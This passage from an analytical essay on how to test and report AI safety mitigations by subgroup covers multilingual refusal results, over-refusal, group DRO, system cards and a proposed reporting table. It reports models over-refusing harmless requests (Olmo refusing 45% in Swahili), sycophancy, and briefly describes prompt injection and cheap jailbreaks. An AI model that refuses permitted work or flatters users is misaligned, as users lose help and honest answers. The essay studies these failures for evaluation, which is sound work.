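| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | Zulu, 6.4% | 6.4% to 5.8% | 4.5% to 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | Amharic, 23.1% | 10.3% to 10.1% | 2.7% to 19.8% |

Olmo's over-refusal rate didn't change in English, but the average over all languages rose sevenfold, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the increase. In Swahili, unsafe answers fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The true over-refusal rate is therefore uncertain, but Olmo still became much more cautious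 in Swahili and not in English.

Neuwinger and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the original requests and keeping all the versions of each together, because versions of the same request are not independent tests. Their automated judge agreed only moderately with two other judges about which answers were unsafe (kappa of 0.40 and 0.46), mostly because it was stricter. On a sample of responses from Apertus and Llama, both other judges confirmed that the full training had reduced unsafe answers.

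Without harmless counterparts, a developer may even choose the wrong mitigation, because methods that make a model refuse harmless requests can score best on harmful ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent and test hundreds of ways to train a small model against jailbreaks, and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. When the agents tried to improve the model's score on a benchmark called HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 29% for the accepted methods. The most extreme rejected method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests.

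### Subgroups kept out of the mitigation

A developer who trains a model on examples from every test subgroup learns little from the test about subgroups that nobody listed. Holding some subgroups out of training gives some indication of how the model will handle them. Neuwinger and colleagues held out 16 languages when they trained Apertus. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 1.1% of harmful prompts in the languages used in training and 2.3% in the held-out languages. They conclude that the model learned refusal behavior that transfers between languages.

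That conclusion holds for most of the 16, but the average hides two exceptions. Apertus failed on 9.7% of prompts in Zulu, hardly better than the original 12.4%, and on 6.9% in Hausa. The other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, and no language apart from Zulu and Hausa exceeded 2.1%. If each language counts equally, these two accounted for about 4% of the non-English failures before training and 20% afterwards.

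An auditor who wants to know about unlisted subgroups should therefore hold out some that differ greatly from the training data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that safety training carried over best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, so Bosnian is an easy test for a model trained on Croatian.

The same applies to kinds of attack. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is reading. When the agents could see scores from only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In the main experiments, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and the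 leading method for each of the ten alignment failures improved results on a held-out benchmark.

A held-out subgroup stops being a fair test once the developer uses it to choose between mitigations. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so they tested the chosen methods again on simulated conversations they hadn't used in the choice. The methods still reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

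### Concentrated and even gains

Olmo's results in Amharic look like a real instance of the 5.3% example. Its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages.

But the Amharic figure may rest on very few answers. Neuwinger and colleagues note that the trained Olmo's average includes at least one language with fewer than 30 scored responses. Three failures in 13 answers would give 23.1%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 54%, which is consistent with no change. The trained model's over-refusal rate was 0% in Amharic but in double digits in most languages, which also suggests that few of its Amharic answers were usable. The result justifies a larger Amharic test, but it is weak evidence that the training made Olmo more dangerous.

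Llama improved much more evenly. Its rate of unsafe answers fell in all 59 languages other than English, and averaged 2.0% in the training languages and 2.1% in the held-out ones. Zulu was again the worst, but its rate fell from 26.9% to 6.4%. The main drawback was that Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

The most even result comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, who worked with 12 European languages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 70B that another developer had altered to stop it refusing, so it gave unsafe answers to 67.9% of harmful prompts. They then trained copies of it to prefer refusals, using examples from different sets of languages.

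| Languages in the training data | Examples | Unsafe answers, average | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 5.1% | Slovenian, 19.8% |
| Six widely used languages | 17,334 | 2.9% | Slovenian, 11.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.0% | Polish, 8.3% |
| All 12, in equal numbers | 34,668 | 0.5% | Slovenian, 1.5% |

English-only training cut the average rate of unsafe responses by more than 90%, but the model still responded unsafely to one in five harmful prompts in Slovenian. With balanced training, the rate was no higher than 1.5% in any language. Part of that advantage may come from having 12 times as many training examples, though the set without English was nearly as large and gave less even results across languages.

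The smaller 8B model did not follow this pattern. Its average rate of unsafe answers was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after balanced training. But the English-only version often replied in the wrong language to prompts in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, which the rate of unsafe answers doesn't capture. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested general knowledge and fluency, but they did not test harmless counterparts to their harmful prompts. Every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, so the even gain across languages may have come with unmeasured over-refusal.

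### Training for the worst subgroup

Balancing the data is an indirect way to protect weak subgroups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does it directly. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error:

minimise Σ w_g L_g(θ),

where w_g is the share of training examples in group g and L_g is the average loss on that group. Group DRO replaces the average with the worst group:

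minimise max_g L_g(θ).

At each stage of training, the program gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, so a group with 1% of the examples can have as much influence as one with 50%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO has no benefit if the network memorises its training data, because the loss is then close to zero for every group. When networks were trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The researchers fixed this by stopping the network from fitting the data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same kind of penalty scored only 37.8%, so the gain required both group DRO and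 the penalty.

The method also worked on text. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, accuracy on the worst group rose from 65.7% to 77.7%.

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, though not on the cases the model handles in use. Labelling a training set this way takes much more work than completing the schema of a test set. Sagawa and colleagues mostly used four or six groups, while the self-harm schema described earlier has 1,080 combinations, most of which would have too few examples to learn from. The method can't protect an unlabelled subgroup, and it ignores severity unless the developer multiplies each group's loss by a severity weight. If a group's labels are poor, its loss will stay high however the model is trained, and training will keep favouring that group at the expense of the others.

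Some developers infer the missing labels, with mixed results. Li and colleagues, who developed CAPRA, tested its inferred groups with five robust training methods on three sets of medical images. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, but balanced accuracy, the average over the diagnoses, fell in four. For one method on chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.2 points and balanced accuracy by 8.5.

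### What the other subgroups lose

Improving accuracy on the worst group can lower it on the others. In the celebrity photographs, group DRO lowered overall accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. The worst group, blond men, made up less than 1% of the training images. If the test had the same mix, the method removed about 390 errors on blond men per 100,000 faces and added about 1,700 on everyone else. In a safety test, more than four extra errors for each one avoided could be acceptable if the rare failures are deadly and the others are minor, but not if all failures are equally serious.

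Chen and colleagues gave their agents a gentler incentive not to neglect any one benchmark. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of the shares. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

The gains were still uneven. The best method against sycophancy scored 26.4% overall. It closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark of feedback about users' work and 33% on one about personal disputes. A geometric mean of 26.4% implies that the method closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third benchmark, which tests whether a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated belief.

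The same study shows how a check for side effects can pass a mitigation that does damage. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a general ability fell entirely below the original model's. With the chosen method, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed because, with 200 test prompts, the check could detect only drops of at least about 11 to 13 points. If the changes were random and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. Several cases used the same original model, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern still points to a real decline.

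Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that abilities are unchanged. To show that a mitigation has not harmed a subgroup, evaluators need the same kind of test they would use to show that its failure rate is below a limit, but with the limit set on the acceptable loss of ability.

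## What a report on a safety mitigation should contain

Few safety benchmarks are published with enough detail for a reader to find a failing subgroup. Most of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on pass rates and do not grade severity, and only 72 (34%) include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. The researchers kept adding benchmarks until they stopped finding new patterns, so the sample is not random and the percentages are a rough guide.

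The review does not report how many benchmarks lack confidence intervals. Its closest figure is that 198 benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, mostly in a disclaimer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks in general and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

### Two system cards

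Developers make many of their claims about mitigations in system cards, which are more detailed than most benchmark papers. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results with and without one mitigation, the system prompt of the company's chat service, which includes safety instructions. Testers sent the model harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the system prompt, the share of responses that helped with the harm fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless prompts on the same subjects rose from 0% to 0.34%.

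Failures fell by 91%, with a small rise in over-refusal, but both figures pool all the areas and languages. If the 112 combinations of area and language had equal numbers of prompts, each would make up less than 1% of the test. The model could still fail on 53% of the prompts in one combination with the system prompt on.

Anthropic's commentary suggests that pooling the scores hides a larger gap in one area. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 1.7 points lower than Claude Opus 5, mostly because of prompts about illegal drugs. If the 16 areas were equal in size, its score on drugs was at least 13 points lower. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection and then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, but some readers would call this one sensible harm reduction. Readers could judge the problem better if the table had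 a row for drugs.

The card does give separate results for a few subjects, including child safety. On that subject, the model failed on 0.10% of single prompts but in 16% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user works towards a harmful goal. With the system prompt, it passed every conversation, which the table reports as 100% with no margin of error. The 6-point margin on the 16% suggests that the test had about 140 conversations. Even if these were independent, passing all 140 would be compatible with a failure rate of 2%. They may not be independent, because several conversations can be generated from the same scenario. In another of Anthropic's tests, 16 scenarios produced 160 conversations.

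OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down its main safety results by category and adds six categories for users under 18. It includes 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. An attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half of those prompts, which makes them a fairer test. A chart plots safety against over-refusal, so readers can check whether the model became safer just by refusing more.

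OpenAI built its main test from difficult real conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A failure rate on deliberately hard cases will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use. That is a good reason not to treat it as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, which is how Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate.

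The same card describes a worse score on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant. Readers also need the number of prompts and a confidence interval for the change.

### Checklists and legal duties

Medicine has reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI systems, including the analysis of their errors (CONSORT-AI), for prediction models (TRIPOD+AI), and for health datasets (STANDING Together). AI developers have model cards, the shorter predecessors of system cards. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single multidimensional safety protocol that developers consistently apply to the most advanced language models.

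Yu and colleagues offer a 37-item checklist for designers of safety benchmarks. Under the checklist, designers should state the risks they exclude, justify their severity scale, give confidence intervals for the main results, compare failure rates with how common each case is in real use, and record the exact version of the judge model. The researchers tried it on AIR-Bench 2024, which fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15, including the one on confidence intervals.

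None of the 37 items asks for results by subgroup. A benchmark could meet all of them and still publish one average.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider the problem from the viewpoint of someone who has to make a decision. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 faults that can make a benchmark mislead its users, and 196 remedies. Each fault starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and each remedy that a benchmark adopts reduces one or both. For example, one fault, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can tune a model to a test if they can run it as often as they like. The AILuminate benchmark restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, down from 0.8, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

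McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks with BenchRisk, and all of them had significant risks in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or coverage. The scores are approximate. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. BenchRisk also adds up the points within each area, so a good total can hide a serious unfixed fault, and a reader learns more from the list of missing remedies than from the score.

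These checklists and NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics are voluntary, but some legal duties do exist. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The framework deals with systemic risks, which could affect society on a large scale. A model that gives bad advice about eating disorders in one language probably isn't a systemic risk, so the law is unlikely to require its developer to publish such a result.

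### A minimum report

The table lists ten things a report on a mitigation should contain. The last column shows where a similar demand or practice already exists. "New" means that there is no clear precedent in either benchmark checklist or either system card.

| Item | Reason | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroups named and dated before testing | Nobody can choose them to suit the results | Clinical trials |
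| Cases, failures and a confidence interval for each subgroup | No failures in 20 cases is much weaker evidence than none in 2,000 | Yu and colleagues, for main results only |
| Each subgroup's share of the test and of deployment | Readers can recalculate the average for real use | Yu and colleagues, in part |
| Severity, with the reasons for each level | Rare failures may do most of the harm | Yu and colleagues |
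| The worst subgroup, corrected for the number tested | The average can hide it, and chance can exaggerate it | Clinical trials, for the correction |
| Responses that became safe and responses that became unsafe | A net improvement can include new failures | New |
| Refusals of harmless counterparts in each subgroup | A model can look safer by refusing everyone | System cards, mostly as an overall rate |
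| Exploratory findings, marked as such | They need a new test before anyone relies on them | Clinical trials |
| Subgroups not tested | Silence looks like a clean result | Yu and colleagues |
| The safeguards in use, and the grader's version and accuracy | A change in either can look like a change in the model | Yu and colleagues, in part |

The main cost of reporting results by subgroup is paying experts to write realistic cases for the most severe subgroups and to grade the responses. Breaking results down by existing labels takes little work, since a developer that writes prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages already knows where each prompt belongs. Computing power is seldom an obstacle, as the size of Zhang and colleagues' study of languages shows. A small developer can limit itself to two or three of the most severe subgroups and, with almost no extra effort, list the ones it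 skipped.

A developer should include rows for subgroups with very few cases, even though their results are noisy. A row with one failure in 12 cases and an interval from 0.2% to 38% shows that the failure rate is highly uncertain. If the row is missing, readers may assume that the rate is close to the average. When the data come from real conversations and a count of one or two could identify somebody, the developer can merge the row with a related subgroup.

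A company's worst subgroup result tends to look worse the more subgroups it tests, so ranking companies by that result will penalise the more careful ones. Comparisons between two companies should therefore use only the subgroups that both have tested.

A report should also state its unit of measurement. Gray Swan reports that in its public red-teaming contests, 2.8% of attempts got past a model's safeguards, but 26% of participants succeeded at least once. Either figure alone would mislead readers about how hard the models were to break.

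The last item in the table matters most when a product has several layers of protection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. With all the production safeguards on, the model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. An early version without the outer filters rarely refused. A report on the finished product alone would have shown a perfect score on this test and missed that one of the two layers was barely working. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. Testing it on new requests would show whether the fix works beyond the test that prompted it.

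### An invented report

Suppose a developer retrains a chat assistant and announces that harmful responses have fallen by 65%. The developer named four subgroups before the training and gave both versions of the model the same 5,000 prompts, drawn at random from real conversations in each subgroup. Each has a harmless counterpart. Severity is measured in arbitrary units, where one insult counts as 1.

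| Subgroup | Prompts | Uses per million | Severity | Failures before | Failures after (95% interval) | Became safe / unsafe | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 240 (8%) | 60, or 2% (1.5–2.6%) | 195 / 15 | 2% to 3% |
| Illegal goods | 1,500 | 1,000 | 10 | 120 (8%) | 45, or 3% (2.2–4.0%) | 85 / 10 | 3% to 5% |
| Self-harm, stated openly | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 12 (4%) | 3, or 1% (0.2–2.9%) | 10 / 1 | 5% to 14% |
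| Self-harm, hinted at in a long conversation | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 8 (4%) | 24, or 12% (7.8–17.3%) | 2 / 18 | 4% to 4% |
| All | 5,000 | 3,500 | | 380 (7.6%) | 132, or 2.6% (2.2–3.1%) | 292 / 44 | 2.6% to 4.3% |

The announcement is true, but in long conversations with a hint of self-harm, the failure rate tripled, rising by 8 points. Of the 20 responses that changed, 18 became unsafe. With a correction for testing four subgroups, the interval for the rise is about 3 to 13 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

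Multiplying uses, failure rates and severity gives an expected harm of 20,960 units per million uses before the training and 27,340 after it, a rise of 30%. Unlike the tripling, this result depends on the deployment shares. Expected harm would have fallen if the long conversations had occurred fewer than about 120 times per million uses instead of 200. The developer should therefore say how it estimated those shares and how far off they might be.

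Two notes belong under the table. The first is an exploratory finding from an auditor who read the 24 failures and noticed that five of the users had switched languages partway through. Nobody has counted how often users switch languages in the conversations that went well, so this is only a reason to run another test. The second note lists what the developer did not test, such as users under 18, voice conversations and any language that makes up less than 1% of use.

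A fair summary would be that the training reduced harmful responses to insults, requests for illegal goods and open statements about self-harm, but made the model more dangerous to people who only hint at self-harm. The model also now refuses about one in seven harmless prompts that openly mention self-harm. On this evidence, the developer should fix the model's behavior in long conversations before release, or keep using the old model for them.

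### Keeping details from attackers

A table of weak points could help people who want to misuse a model, but how much it helps depends on the harm. In the invented report, the person at risk is usually the user, so the self-harm rows are of little use to an attacker but very useful to a school choosing an assistant. However, a row about weapons that named the phrasing that works best would be close to a set of instructions.

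Secrecy protects a model more when the model is expensive to break. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 for $24, so hiding a weakness in a model like that would delay attackers very little. If a model costs thousands of dollars to break, a published hint could save an attacker a substantial amount of money.

Developers can address this by disclosing more to some readers than to others. The public table can give one result for a broad hazard, such as biological misuse, while an outside auditor sees the results for narrow subgroups, the prompts and the transcripts. Gray Swan already does something similar by keeping its test items private.

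A developer could also abuse this arrangement by calling any embarrassing result a security risk. To prevent that, the developer should state in the public report how many subgroups it withholds and why, and the auditor should confirm that the overall figures include them. The auditor must be free to publish. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days after it received access, and received an updated version of the model a week later. SecureBio described the problem publicly on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. By then the details were less useful to an attacker, and readers could still learn that one layer had failed.

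Private audits also have limits. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, long enough to find a glaring weakness but probably too short to establish that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000. Auditors depend on developers for access and sometimes for income, so a report should state who paid for the audit and what the auditor was not allowed to see.

### Training on the published list

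Once a list of subgroups is public, developers will train their models to do well on those subgroups. This is partly desirable, because the listed subgroups are ones where failures do serious harm. But a model may learn the wording of the test and remain unsafe on similar requests.

McGregor and colleagues describe a conflict between using a benchmark for research and using it for decisions. Researchers make faster progress with a test they can download, but its prompts end up in training data, so its score soon becomes a poor basis for decisions. McGregor and colleagues think only benchmarks meant for real-world decisions need to be private. In a report on a mitigation, the developer can publish the definition of each subgroup while keeping the prompts private and replacing them regularly.

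Private prompts do not help with subgroups that are missing from the list. An auditor can cover some of these by choosing a few extra subgroups, making a dated record of them before the test, and revealing them only afterwards. This prevents the developer from preparing for them and the auditor from choosing them to fit the results.

### Readers who want one number

Most people who use these results will not read a table with eight columns. Buyers compare products, journalists need a headline, and managers have to approve or stop a release. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety is "not a scalar property of a model", because it also depends on the tools, people and organisations around it. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise want separate results for capability, behaviour under attack and developer disclosure. They are right about measurement,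 but people still have to make decisions, and they will use a composite index if the developer offers nothing simpler than the full table.

A headline would need only two numbers, the overall change in the failure rate and the change in the worst-affected severe subgroup. In the invented report, failures fell from 7.6% to 2.6% overall but rose from 4% to 12% in long conversations with a hint of self-harm. Giving both results in one sentence lets readers see the increase alongside the overall improvement.

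For a release decision, a fixed limit on the failure rate in each severe subgroup works better than a weighted average, in which a large enough improvement on insults can make up for more failures on self-harm. If the limit applies to the upper confidence bound, the developer also has a reason to collect more test cases.
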